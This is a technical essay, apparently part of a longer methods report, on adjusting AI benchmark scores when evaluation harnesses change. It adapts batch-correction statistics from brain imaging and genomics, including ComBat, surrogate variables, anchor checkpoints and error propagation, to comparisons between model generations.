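A region of the cortex has a thickness whether or not anyone scans it. Scanners can measure it inaccurately, and ComBat is meant to bring their measurements closer together. A model's success rate, by contrast, exists only when a harness presents the tasks, supplies the tools and marks the answers.

In Cursor's results, the gain from Opus 4.6 (max) to Opus 4.8 (max) is 6.0 points on the strict harness and 14.8 on the standard one. Neither is a measurement error. The average-based correction gave 11.1, which is close to the average of the two gains (10.4) but wrong for both harnesses. An additive model tends to produce a number like this, which doesn't match the gain on any harness people run. Here the strict result is clearly the better measure of coding skill, because the benchmark isn't supposed to test whether a model can look up a published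 fix. When two harnesses differ in their tools or time limits, there may be no such obvious choice.

One position is that evaluators should run every model in the same harness. Epoch AI says that a standardised scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, and warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues point out that any shift that affects all the models equally then cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's.

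On this view, a correction should estimate the score that a checkpoint would have got on the common harness. If the checkpoint is still available, the evaluator can check the estimate by running the checkpoint on that harness. An average shift is enough when the anchors' shifts differ by little more than repeated runs of one anchor do. Otherwise, the evaluator needs separate corrections for groups of models, or new runs.

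The objection to a common harness is that it is never neutral. On the 82 hard tasks, GPT-5.5 was 7.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 when each used its developer's harness, but only 3.6 points ahead when both used Terminus-2. The second comparison holds more constant but leaves out tools that users of these models would normally have.

The other position is to treat the model and its harness as one system. Liu and colleagues advise organisations choosing a model to test it in the harness they intend to use. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. It also measured how well each model and harness fit together, relative to the model's best harness. Epoch AI also accepts this approach for finding out what the frontier of AI can do, because it says evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code for that purpose.

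If the goal is to evaluate the whole system, a developer's improvement to its own harness is real progress, and ComBat should leave it in, because removing it would understate what the product can do. Correcting for the evaluator's own changes, such as a new scoring rule or a different memory limit, still makes sense because these changes don't alter the product, although Anthropic's own models gained unequal amounts from extra resources. Harness versions therefore need two labels, one for the parts that belong to the product and one for the parts that belong to the test.

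Zhang and colleagues accept that people deploy whole systems, but argue that anyone who uses a score to compare models has to isolate the model's contribution. I agree, though that contribution may not be a single number. Bulut estimated the abilities of 25 models on Terminal-Bench without using any Terminus-2 runs, and these estimates correlated at 0.95 with the same models' abilities in Terminus-2. Something about a model clearly carries over from one harness to another, enough to rank models that differ widely but not to tell whether a new release is 6 points better than the last one or 11.

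For a comparison that close, the choice of anchor matters more than the choice of statistical method. Suppose again that Opus 4.8 (max) had run only on the standard harness. Correcting its score by the average drop across the model's four lower effort settings would leave it 3.8 points too high. Using the drop at xhigh, the next setting down, would leave an error of 0.9 points.

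## When the harness change was not recorded

Using ComBat requires knowing which harness version produced each score, and sometimes nobody recorded it. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), whose data Beer and colleagues used to test longitudinal ComBat, sent nine of its sites a faulty scanning protocol. It switched off autoshim, an automatic adjustment of the magnetic field, on one manufacturer's 1.5-tesla scanners. The fault lasted until mid-2007, and these scanners don't save the autoshim setting in their image files.

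The researchers found the mistake only because every site scanned a test object, called a phantom, after each participant. *Measurement of MRI scanner performance with the ADNI phantom* (Gunter, Bernstein and colleagues, 2009) describes it as a water-filled ball 20 cm across with 160 small spheres at known positions. Software locates the spheres and calculates how much the scanner has stretched or squeezed the image in each direction.

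The fault made measurements of head length less repeatable but didn't shift their average. When Gunter and colleagues compared pairs of scans of the same person's skull, the head-to-foot scale had a standard deviation of 0.51%, compared with 0.20% on other manufacturers' scanners with autoshim on. An evaluator who looked only for a shift in average scores would miss a fault like this.

Beer and colleagues list the missing autoshim setting as a limitation of their study. They defined a batch by the site and the scanner's manufacturer, model, head coil and field strength, so scans from before and after the repair could share a batch. ComBat would then estimate one spread for both periods, which would probably be too small for the early scans and too large for the later ones.

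Labels can also be wrong. Five ADNI sites misreported part of their scanner hardware, so the researchers applied the wrong distortion correction to those sites' images until the phantom scans revealed the error.

AI evaluators have met unrecorded changes too, such as the Perspective API's unannounced retraining and ChatGPT-5's reversal under an unchanged name.

The closest parallel to autoshim is the memory limit, which Anthropic's system enforced more strictly than the system behind the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard did. A mismatch with the leaderboard's scores helped expose the difference, but an evaluator with a private benchmark has no leaderboard to compare with. Anthropic's engineers have also seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. They haven't measured this effect, and it wouldn't show up in a harness version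 number.

### Surrogate variable analysis

Genomics researchers have a method for finding influences that nobody recorded. Leek and Storey (2007), in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, start from the fact that a hidden factor usually affects many features at once, while random noise affects each one separately. For feature $i$ in sample $j$, their model is

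$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + f_i(y_j) + \sum_k \lambda_{ki}h_{kj} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's baseline and $f_i(y_j)$ is the effect of the variable under study, such as a disease. Each $h_k$ is a surrogate variable, which gives every sample a value for a hidden influence, and $\lambda_{ki}$ is the strength of that influence on feature $i$. In model evaluation, the features would be benchmarks, the samples would be runs, and $y_j$ might be the model's release date.

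The method has four steps:

1. Fit the effect of the known variable, subtract it, and look for patterns that many features share in the residuals. To decide which patterns are real, shuffle each feature's residuals among the samples many times. This destroys any shared pattern, so a real one should explain more of the variation than the shuffled data do.
2. Find the features most closely associated with each real pattern.
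3. Return to the original data for those features and calculate the surrogate variable from them. The residuals can't contain any part of the hidden factor that is correlated with the known variable, but the original data can.
4. Add the surrogate variables to the final regression as covariates.

Leek and Storey tested this on 1,000 simulated studies, each with 1,000 genes and 20 samples. A disease affected 300 of the genes, and an unrecorded factor affected another 300, with some overlap. The method correctly found one hidden factor in 99.5% of the studies, and its estimate had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true factor.

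They then made the hidden factor correlate with the disease, at 0.50 on average. The method still found one factor in 94.5% of the studies, and the estimated factor's average correlation with the true one was 0.94. But the standard deviation of that correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.22, so the estimate must have been poor in some studies, and in real data nobody would know which ones.

The algorithm assumes more features than samples, but an evaluator with ten benchmarks (the features) and 40 runs (the samples) has fewer. A fault in only one benchmark would also be hard to find, because no other benchmark shares its pattern.

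Surrogate variables also aren't labeled with what they represent. In a study of kidney tissue from 133 patients, Leek and Storey hid the tissue type from the method, and the top surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with it. But tissue type is a biological difference rather than a technical one. In *Increased DNA methylation of SLFN12 in CD4+ and CD8+ T cells*, a study of multiple sclerosis, the first surrogate variable closely matched the type of chip used for the measurements, while the third and fourth best matched participants' ages. Removing all of them as technical noise would have removed some of the effect of age.

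An evaluator can get a clue to what a surrogate variable reflects by plotting it against the date of each run. If it jumps on the same date for old and new models, the harness is a likely cause, but if it follows the models' release dates, it may well reflect capability.

### Controls that should not change

Another family of methods, called removal of unwanted variation, uses measurements that the variable under study can't affect. Hu and colleagues describe a version for brain scans called RAVEL. Leaving out the baseline, and with one known variable $x$ and one hidden factor $z$, its model for feature $v$ in scan $j$ is

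$$y_{vj} = \beta_v x_j + \theta_v z_j + \varepsilon_{vj}.$$

The researcher chooses control voxels that have no association with $x$, so $\beta_v = 0$. Any pattern those voxels share must then come from $z$. RAVEL estimates $z$ from the controls, estimates $\theta_v$ for every other voxel by regression, and subtracts $\theta_v z_j$.

The ADNI phantom works on the same principle, but it measures the scanner's distortion directly. Gunter and colleagues tested it using participants' skulls, which don't change size as the brain shrinks. The table gives the standard deviation of the scale between two scans of the same person.

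| Scans | Left to right | Front to back | Head to foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.26% | 0.23% | 0.34% |
| Corrected with the same phantom both times | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.20% |
| Corrected with a different phantom each time | 0.19% | 0.31% | 0.20% |
| Autoshim off, corrected with the same phantom | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.51% |

The correction helped in all three directions as long as the phantom stayed the same. When a site had replaced its phantom between scans, the front-to-back scale was less repeatable with the correction than without it, because the phantoms differed slightly in that direction. The correction also shifted the average by about 0.45%. With autoshim off, the phantom scans showed that something was wrong but couldn't be used to correct it.

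A good control for AI evaluation responds to changes in the harness but doesn't depend on a model's ability. One option is a script that submits the known correct solution to every task. It should always score 100%, so a lower score points to a broken software package, a stricter limit or a scoring fault. Another is a set of stored answers that the evaluator sends to the judge at every evaluation. Their text never changes, so if their marks change by more than the judge's normal variation, the judge or its instructions must have changed.

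A multiple-choice quiz that is easy for every model is a poor control, because its scores can't rise and a change in the tools or the memory limit won't affect them.

(Surrogate variable analysis can use controls too. According to *An Efficient Approach to Screening Epigenome-Wide Data*, its software has a "supervised" setting for studies with known controls.)

### Inferring the groups from the scores

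If an unrecorded change shifts scores far enough, a histogram may have two humps, one from before the change and one from after. Horng, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized ComBat harmonization methods for radiomic features with multi-modal distributions*, use such humps to create the missing batch labels. They fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a feature's distribution as two overlapping bell curves:

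$$p(x) = \phi\,N(x \mid \mu_1, \sigma_1) + (1-\phi)\,N(x \mid \mu_2, \sigma_2),$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the data in the first curve. Their program fits this model to every feature and rejects any fit that puts less than 25% of the scans in one group. It then chooses a single feature's model by a standard statistical criterion and uses it to divide the scans into two groups. ComBat treats those groups as batches. Afterwards, the researchers can run ComBat again for any batch labels they do have.

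They tested the method on lung scans from two public collections, with 84 and 193 patients, and extracted image features with two programs, CapTK and PyRadiomics. The scans differed in sharpness because computers had reconstructed them in different ways. The table gives the percentage of features whose distributions differed significantly between sharper and less sharp scans, so lower is better.

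| Collection and program | Uncorrected | ComBat with the known label | ComBat with the inferred groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung3, CapTK | 18% | 21% | 28% | 10% |
| Lung3, PyRadiomics | 43% | 25% | 44% | 15% |
| Radiogenomics, CapTK | 42% | 43% | 45% | 25% |
| Radiogenomics, PyRadiomics | 69% | 29% | 62% | 19% |

Without the real label, the inferred groups left the differences about as large as before, and in one case larger. They helped when ComBat also had the real label, probably because they removed humps in the distribution that violated its assumption of normal errors. An evaluator who has lost the labels would be in the situation shown in the fourth column.

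Benchmark scores can have two humps for many reasons. Reasoning models may score far above the others, or a table may mix small models with large ones. The mixture model uses only the scores, so it can't distinguish these cases from a harness change. Because of the 25% rule, the mixture model also can't find a change that affected only the latest nine runs in a table of 40.

It is safer to infer the groups from information other than the scores. Hu and colleagues describe AutoComBat, which can group scans by the technical details stored with each image. An evaluator could do the same with package versions, error messages and response times from the logs. Some of these also depend on the model, since one that reasons for longer responds more slowly, but they are less closely tied to ability than the scores.

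### When the hidden factor is the capability gain

Suppose that an unrecorded harness change happens on the day the evaluator starts testing a new generation of models. Let $x_j$ be 0 for the old generation and 1 for the new, and let $z_j$ be 0 before the harness change and 1 after it. Every run then has $z_j = x_j$, and the model becomes

$$y_{vj} = (\beta_v + \theta_v)\,x_j + \varepsilon_{vj}.$$

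The scores contain only the sum of the capability gain $\beta_v$ and the harness effect $\theta_v$, so the two are confounded, as they are when two checkpoints are each run on a different harness. Here, the evaluator also doesn't know that the harness changed.

The result of surrogate variable analysis depends on whether the evaluator includes model generation as a known variable. If the evaluator includes it, step 1 subtracts the whole difference between generations, including the harness effect. The residuals then contain no trace of the harness change, so the method finds no hidden factor, and the evaluator may conclude that the harness was stable. If the evaluator leaves generation out, the difference between old and new models will probably be the strongest pattern in the data. The method will then identify that difference as a hidden factor, and adjusting for it will remove the capability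 gain along with the harness effect.

A mixture model can also make the second mistake if the new generation is far enough ahead to form its own hump. In *Improved generalized ComBat methods for harmonization of radiomic features* (2022), Horng, Singh and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in their own data. They note that the mixture model can't distinguish technical groups from clinical ones, so they ran ComBat once with the inferred group as a batch to remove and once with it as a covariate to protect.

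Removing the inferred groups produced the cleanest-looking data. To test whether useful information had survived, the researchers used the corrected features to predict how long patients would live. They scored the predictions with the c-statistic, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Collection and program | Uncorrected | Inferred groups removed | Inferred groups protected |
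|---|---|---|---|
| Lung3, CapTK | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Lung3, PyRadiomics | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Radiogenomics, CapTK | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Radiogenomics, PyRadiomics | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

In the first row, removing the groups made the predictions no better than chance. The differences in the other rows are small compared with their uncertainty. In one of the four sets, the inferred groups were associated with the patients' sex and tumour type and with the scanner's manufacturer, so the groups may have reflected both biological and technical differences. Horng and colleagues also suggest that correcting the data several times in succession may have distorted them.

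The equivalent mistake with benchmark scores would be a correction that makes old and new models' scores agree by removing the real progress between them. Better agreement between batches after correction is therefore not evidence that an inferred batch was real.

Controls can detect a harness change but can't measure how much it affected a real model's coding score. If the score of the script that submits correct solutions falls from 100% to 96% on the day of the release, the evaluator knows only that the harness changed. RAVEL estimates the effect with a regression on $x$ and $z$, which fails when the two are identical. In that case, the evaluator needs an anchor checkpoint that ran both before and after the change.

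### Finding the date of a change

Change-point detection looks for the moment when a series of measurements moves to a new level. For a series of $T$ measurements, a simple version tries every possible dividing point $k$ and calculates

$$Z_k = \frac{|\text{average after } k - \text{average up to } k|}{\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{T-k}}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in one measurement. The likeliest date is the one with the largest $Z_k$. Because the method tries many dates, that value has to exceed a higher threshold than usual. With 20 measurements there are 19 possible dates, and a threshold of about 3, instead of the usual 1.96, keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%.

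Gunter and colleagues used a different procedure to find steps in the phantom measurements. It starts with the four consecutive measurements that agree most closely, then adds neighbouring ones until it reaches a measurement too far from the group. It sets that group aside and repeats the search until no run of four remains. A person then checks the result by eye. The measurements from one scanner formed four groups, separated by two recalibrations in 2006 and an upgrade in 2007. Each recalibration changed the scale by about 0.2%, more than five times the noise in a single measurement.

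Harness changes are usually much harder to detect. On a benchmark with 500 items, a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 3-point change is only about 1.5 standard errors. With ten weekly runs before the change and ten after, $Z_k$ would typically be about 3.3, just above the threshold. Two weeks after the change, with 18 runs before and two after, $Z_k$ would be about 2.0, which is below the threshold, so the evaluator would have no reason to act.

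A harness change can show up in crash rates sooner than in scores. In Anthropic's test, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% between the strictest and loosest memory settings, and the success rate rose by 6 points. With 1,000 independent attempts under each setting, the fall in infrastructure errors would be about seven standard errors, while the rise in the success rate would be less than three. An evaluator could therefore also track timeouts, empty replies and answers the scorer can't read.

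Change-point detection can date an unrecorded harness change only if the scores come from something that should stay the same. If the evaluator applies it to the scores of successive new models, it will pick out the dates when much better models were released instead of the date the harness changed.

### Re-running unchanged checkpoints

Evaluators can detect unrecorded harness changes by treating a few open-weight checkpoints as phantoms and rerunning them at every evaluation. They store the weights, keep the software that runs the checkpoints fixed, and test the checkpoints with the current version of the harness. If the scores move by more than chance would explain, something in the harness has changed.

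How small a change this can detect depends on the noise. For two independent runs of one checkpoint on 500 items, with 70% accuracy, the difference between the scores has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} = 0.029,$$

or 2.9 points. For the average difference over eight such checkpoints, it is $2.9/\sqrt{8}$, or about 1.0 point.

This calculation treats the two runs as if they had used different items. In fact, each checkpoint answers the same 500 questions both times, and most of its results will be the same. Comparing the runs item by item makes use of this. If a share $d$ of the results changes between runs, in either direction, the standard error with $N$ items is about

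$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}.$$

If the results were independent, $d$ would be 42% and the standard error would again be 2.9 points. If only 10% of results change, the standard error is 1.4 points for one checkpoint and 0.5 for eight. A 10% share is plausible, since repeated runs in METR's data all had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The table also gives the smallest shift the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors.

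| Comparison | Checkpoints | Standard error | Smallest shift likely to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 1 | 2.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Independent runs | 8 | 1.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Paired by item, 10% of results change | 1 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Paired by item, 10% of results change | 8 | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |

With eight paired checkpoints, an evaluator would easily notice the 6 points between Anthropic's extreme memory settings. One unpaired checkpoint would often miss them.

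Pairing also identifies the items to investigate. Suppose 50 of a checkpoint's 500 results change. If 25 go from pass to fail and 25 from fail to pass, the score stays the same and there is no sign of a shift. If 40 go from pass to fail and only 10 the other way, the score falls by 6 points, more than four standard errors, and the evaluator can read the transcripts of the 40 new failures.

The figures for eight checkpoints are valid only if the errors in the checkpoints' scores are independent. If the evaluator runs all eight on the same afternoon and the servers are slow, all eight scores may drop together, and averaging them won't remove that shared error. Anthropic recommends running coding evaluations at several times and on several days to average out this noise. The evaluator can measure it by rerunning the anchors a few times while the harness is known to be stable.

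Comparing each result with the first run as well as the previous one can also reveal gradual changes in the harness. Gunter and colleagues saw some scanners drift slowly between recalibrations. If harness changes lowered the score by half a point at each of eight evaluations, no single step would stand out, but the total drop would be 4 points.

If the anchors reveal a change, the evaluator can supply the missing batch label. The change happened between two known dates, and the differences in the anchors' scores estimate its size. If the evaluator runs the anchors alongside each new model, it will be clear whether each later model was evaluated before or after the change.

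### What the anchors miss

Some harness changes affect only new models. When Epoch AI added tools only for OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.1, re-running older checkpoints would not have revealed the change. The evaluator can partly solve this by adding a recent open-weight model to the anchor set every few months. The old anchors should stay in the set for a while, because replacing them all at once would leave no model common to the old and new sets.

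Old checkpoints may also be too simple for a harness change to affect their scores, even when the change applies to them. Brain researchers have a similar problem with phantoms. *Harmonization of Brain Diffusion MRI* (Pinto, Paolella and colleagues, 2020) advises against using phantom measurements to correct human scans because a phantom lacks the complexity of a brain, although it stays stable for years, never moves during a scan and is easy to duplicate. Similarly, cutting the time limit from eight hours to four won't affect a small model that stops after five minutes, but a stronger model might lose many of its successes. A stable anchor score therefore shows only that nothing changed for models like the anchor.

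The evaluator can't detect a change in a provider's servers from checkpoints run locally either. If a provider shortens its models' replies or sends requests to different hardware, the change affects only that provider's models. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can run the same weights locally and through the provider, with the same settings. A gap that suddenly appears between the two scores suggests that the provider's service has changed.

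An evaluator has no local copy of a closed model to compare with. Re-running the model under the same name can show that its score has changed, and if the local anchor models' scores have stayed stable, the evaluator's own harness is a less likely cause. But the evaluator can't tell whether the company changed the model or the system that serves it. Unless the company explains what it changed, the evaluator should treat the results from before and after as coming from two different checkpoints.

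## Testing a correction and carrying its error forward

Every corrected score contains an estimate of the harness effect, and that estimate is wrong by some unknown amount. The usual formulas for error bars leave this error out because they treat corrected scores as if they had been measured on the new harness.

Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, and the harness effect estimated from the anchors has a standard error of 3 points. The evaluator adds the estimated effect to every old score and then compares checkpoints.

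| Comparison | Standard error if the evaluator ignores the correction's error | Real standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints from the old harness | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| One checkpoint from each harness | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Average of ten old checkpoints and average of ten new ones | 0.9 | 3.1 |

An error in the correction shifts all the old scores up or down by the same amount, so it cancels when you compare two checkpoints that were both scored on the old harness. It doesn't cancel when one checkpoint was scored on the old harness and the other on the new one, and averaging over more checkpoints doesn't reduce it. The same error affects a trend line fitted to scores from both harnesses.

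### Effective and nominal sample size

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, worked out how much this matters for gene-expression data. They start from a two-way model, which has one term for the group and one for the batch:

$$Y_{ijr} = \alpha + \beta_j + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{ijr}.$$

For an evaluator, $i$ is the harness version, $j$ is the checkpoint and $r$ is the run. The correction subtracts an estimate $\hat\gamma_i$ of the harness effect, which leaves

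$$\tilde Y_{ijr} = \alpha + \beta_j + (\gamma_i - \hat\gamma_i) + \varepsilon_{ijr}.$$

The term in brackets is the same for every run on version $i$, so the correction in effect replaces the original batch effect with a new one, made of its own estimation error. This helps if the original effect was large, but it can make things worse if the effect was small and there are few data.

If every checkpoint has the same share of its runs on each version, the new error affects all the checkpoints equally and cancels. Otherwise it favours some over others. Say checkpoint A ran five times on the old harness and once on the new one, and checkpoint B ran once on the old and five times on the new. If a single run has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between A and B on one version has variance $\sigma^2/\nu_i$, where

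$$\nu_i = \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}} = \frac{1}{1/5 + 1/1} = 0.83.$$

The two versions together give an effective sample size of $0.83 + 0.83 = 1.67$, so the variance of the estimated difference is $\sigma^2/1.67$. An analysis that ignores the harness after the correction sees six runs of A and six of B. It uses the nominal size,

$$\nu_0 = \frac{1}{1/6 + 1/6} = 3,$$

and reports a variance of $\sigma^2/3$, which is too small by a factor of 1.8.

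If one run has a standard deviation of 3 points, the real standard error of the difference is 2.3 points, but the reported one is 1.7. A 4-point lead for B would look significant because it is 2.3 times the reported standard error, but it is only 1.7 times the real one. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 14% of the time.

Adding runs in the same proportions shortens the error bars but leaves them too short by the same factor. With 50 and 10 runs instead of five and one, the effective size is 16.7 and the nominal size is 30, so the ratio is still 1.8. Splitting the original 12 runs evenly, with three of each checkpoint on each version, would raise the effective size to 3. In the medical study by Wang and colleagues, every model ran equally often under every harness, so the two sizes match. If A ran only on the old harness and B only on the new one, the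 effective size would be zero.

### 2,011 genes or 11

Nygaard and colleagues re-analysed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version. The experiment had 34 samples treated with the original drug, 11 with the generic and 60 with other substances, spread over 17 chips. Several chips held samples from only one of the two drugs. After ComBat, with treatment as a covariate, 2,011 genes appeared to respond differently to the two drugs, at a threshold meant to keep false positives to about 5% of the genes selected. When the researchers left the data uncorrected and included the chip in the final model instead, 11 genes passed.

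A gap that large doesn't by itself show which number is wrong. But the researchers also got far too many small $p$-values when they replaced the measurements with random numbers and kept the layout of the chips.

In their milder second example, from the supporting material of the original ComBat paper, the count fell from 1,003 genes to 377. The three batches held 6 treated samples and 2 controls, 3 treated and 4 controls, and 9 treated and 6 controls. By the formula above, the variance is too small by only 6%, and Nygaard and colleagues say the two sets of $p$-values don't differ hugely. Counts of "significant" results can evidently change a lot when the $p$-values change a little, so the drop from 2,011 to 11 doesn't show how wrong any single comparison was.

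### One joint model

The simplest remedy is to skip the corrected table and estimate the checkpoint and harness effects in one model. The item response model with a harness term, which the evaluator can use with anchors, does this. Because it estimates both effects together, its error bar for the difference between two checkpoints includes the uncertainty in the harness effect.

Statisticians who write correction software also recommend this. In *removeBatchEffect*, the help page for a function that subtracts batch effects from gene data, Smyth and de Graaf say not to use the function before fitting a linear model, but to include the batch in the model instead. For AI benchmarks, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for explicit statistical models over simple averages in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, partly because such models can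 show where the variation in scores comes from.

A joint model can also test whether a single harness effect fits every model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) fitted a regression to passes and failures with and without a separate scaffold effect for each model, and the separate effects improved the fit far more than chance would explain. The study's prediction before the results came in was that weaker models would depend more on the scaffold. But at the harder level, Claude Opus, the more capable model, showed the strongest gains from structured scaffolds, so even a sensible guess about the direction of such differences can be wrong.

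Hardy and colleagues carry the uncertainty further, into the ranking itself. Their Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of model, scaffold, task and benchmark effects, and they recalculate the ranking for each set. For many pairs of neighbouring models, either order is nearly equally likely. The estimates agreed better with four benchmarks outside the analysis than simple average scores did (a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46). This is encouraging, but each comparison includes only 6 to 20 models.

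A joint model makes ComBat unnecessary for testing whether B beats A or estimating how fast a model line is improving. It can also pool information across benchmarks, as ComBat does, by treating the harness's effects on them as draws from one distribution. ComBat is still useful when many people need one table of corrected scores for charts and further analysis, or when the spread of scores differs a lot between harness versions, a difference that simple joint models ignore.

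### Allowing for the correlation

An evaluator who does need the corrected table can repair the final analysis. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*, whose authors include one of ComBat's inventors, point out that the correction makes the scores depend on each other, because it calculates each batch effect from all the scores in the batch. For a simple shift, the resulting correlations depend only on which groups ran in which batches. Their method, ComBat+Cor, has three steps:

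1. Run ComBat as usual.
2. Calculate the correlations from the layout, and add a little artificial noise (1% in their main test) so that the next step has a solution.
3. Run the final comparison with a regression that allows for correlated errors.

The test used simulated data with the layout of a real bladder cancer study, which had 57 samples in five very uneven batches. Of the 20,000 genes, 2,000 differed between patients and controls. The table gives the share of the other 18,000 that came out as significant at the 5% level when batch averages differed only slightly.

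| Method | False positives, small differences in spread | False positives, large differences in spread |
|---|---|---|
| ComBat, then an ordinary test | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| ComBat+Cor | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| One joint model | 5.1% | 8.1% |

When differences in spread are small, ComBat+Cor and the joint model both work, but plain ComBat doesn't. When they are large, the joint model produces too many false positives and finds 90% of real effects, compared with 98% for plain ComBat. ComBat+Cor is too cautious in that case, and Li and colleagues prefer plain ComBat. They also recommend it for balanced layouts.

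On the multiple sclerosis data, ComBat+Cor reduced the number of significant genes from 1,928 to none. (Their count after ComBat differs slightly from Nygaard and colleagues' 2,011.)

According to Hu and colleagues, researchers have validated the method only in genomics, and it can't help with charts or other analyses that have no way to allow for correlated data.

### Resampling the whole procedure

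The third remedy works with any correction. The evaluator draws a new set of anchors at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and redoes everything from the log-odds conversion to the final comparison. After 1,000 rounds, the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Each round has to repeat the correction, because resampling already corrected scores would leave out the error in the correction.

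The evaluator should resample checkpoints rather than runs. With few anchors, even resampling checkpoints gives intervals that are too narrow. For METR's five anchors, a simple resampling interval for the average effect would be more than a third narrower than the interval from the $t$ distribution.

Hu and colleagues list two versions of ComBat that could help. One uses resampling to estimate the batch effects. The other is fully Bayesian and produces a distribution for each effect instead of a single value. An evaluator could draw many sets of effects from these distributions, correct the table with each set, and repeat the final analysis on each corrected table.

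### Random numbers

Before relying on these methods for real scores, an evaluator can run four tests, starting with the one that takes the least work. In this first test, from Nygaard and colleagues, the evaluator keeps the table's layout (which checkpoints ran on which harness version) but replaces the scores with random ones that contain no real differences, then runs the correction and the final comparison. Over 1,000 repetitions, about 5% of the comparisons should be significant at the 5% level, but the five-and-one layout would give about 14%.

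In *Simulating ComBat*, Zindler, Frieling and colleagues (2020) simulated 48 samples on six chips that measure chemical marks on DNA at about 758,000 sites. They set ComBat to preserve any difference between cases and controls, although the simulated data had none.

| Arrangement of cases and controls | Average number of false discoveries |
|---|---|
| Unbalanced across chips | 109,097 |
| Random | 5,597 |
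| Balanced | 3,160 |

The last row is surprising because Nygaard and colleagues consider balanced layouts safe. The result probably arose partly because ComBat had to estimate effects for six chips and for eight positions on each chip from only 48 samples. The final test did not account for the degrees of freedom used by these estimates.

In the unbalanced layout, false discoveries rose with study size, from about 156,000 with 48 samples to 480,000 with 576. Each chip held only eight samples, so the larger study used 72 chips instead of six without making any batch bigger. An evaluator who treats every small software release as a new batch would have a similar problem.

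Simulated benchmark scores should include an ability component shared across each checkpoint's scores, because independent random numbers would make ComBat's pooling look better than it is. Repeating the test with an artificial harness effect added, as Zindler and colleagues did with batch effects, is also useful. Passing these tests shows only that the arithmetic works when the assumptions hold.

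### An upgrade that never happened

The second test uses real scores from a period when the harness stayed the same. The evaluator picks a date, pretends an upgrade happened then, and runs the correction. The estimated harness effect should be close to zero. Trying several dates gives a realistic error bar. If pretend upgrades produce estimates of up to 5 points, an estimate of 6 points for a real upgrade is weak evidence that the upgrade changed the scores.

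*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an audit with suitable data. It tested three successive generations of each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) with one fixed procedure, using five trust benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals. Each benchmark had 200 questions and three versions of the prompt, making 180 evaluations in total.

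The evaluation procedure was the same throughout, so any difference in scores between generations comes from changes in the models. If someone assumed that the harness had changed between the second and third generations, comparing the four lines' average scores before and after would give false harness effects ranging from −5.6 points on the truthfulness benchmark to +6.3 on one of the bias benchmarks. After allowing for a straight-line trend across the generations, the false effects still range from −5.0 to +3.0, and the one that was +6.3 becomes −5.0. Scoring the same model lines before and after an upgrade is therefore no substitute for scoring the same checkpoints.

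Some of the movement between generations must be noise, and Fan and colleagues estimated how much by simulating a reference with no drift. For each line, benchmark and prompt, they pooled the answers from all three generations into a single success rate. They then simulated the scores that three checkpoints with exactly that rate would get by chance, averaged them over the prompts, and measured the average absolute change from one generation to the next. They repeated the simulation 5,000 times.

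| | Average change between generations |
|---|---|
| Observed, over 40 changes | 8.00 points |
| No-drift reference, mean | 2.22 points |
| No-drift reference, 99.9th percentile | 3.30 points |

The reference isn't zero because noise always produces some change, and rises and falls don't cancel when their direction is ignored. The observed drift was 3.6 times the reference mean. The drift stayed between 6.36 and 9.43 points when Fan and colleagues left out any one benchmark or model line, and it was 7.68 points for generations with the same number of parameters. Nearly half of the changes were falls.

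The researchers call the ratio an effect size, not a significance test. The simulation treats all answers as independent, but every checkpoint answered the same questions, which makes the real noise smaller than simulated, and the three prompts share a checkpoint, which makes it larger. At worst, if the prompts added no independent information, the reference mean would rise to about 3.8 points, still less than half of the observed drift.

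Other limits are harder to fix. The researchers didn't keep the answers to individual questions, so nobody can run a paired test on them. The second generation of each model line is used to calculate two of the changes, so the 40 changes aren't independent. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, two of them with labels derived from simple rules, and all the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer. The size of the drift may therefore be quite different for larger models or standard benchmarks.

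An evaluator can build the same kind of reference for a harness upgrade by pooling each anchor's results from both versions and simulating the two scores. The evaluator can then check whether the observed shifts are larger than chance would produce.

### A held-out anchor

The third test compares the correction's predictions with actual scores. The evaluator leaves out one anchor checkpoint, estimates the harness effect from the others, and uses that estimate to predict the omitted anchor's score on the new harness. The evaluator then repeats this for each of the other anchors. Brain researchers use a similar safeguard. In *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements*, one version of ComBat used parameters estimated on a separate training set.

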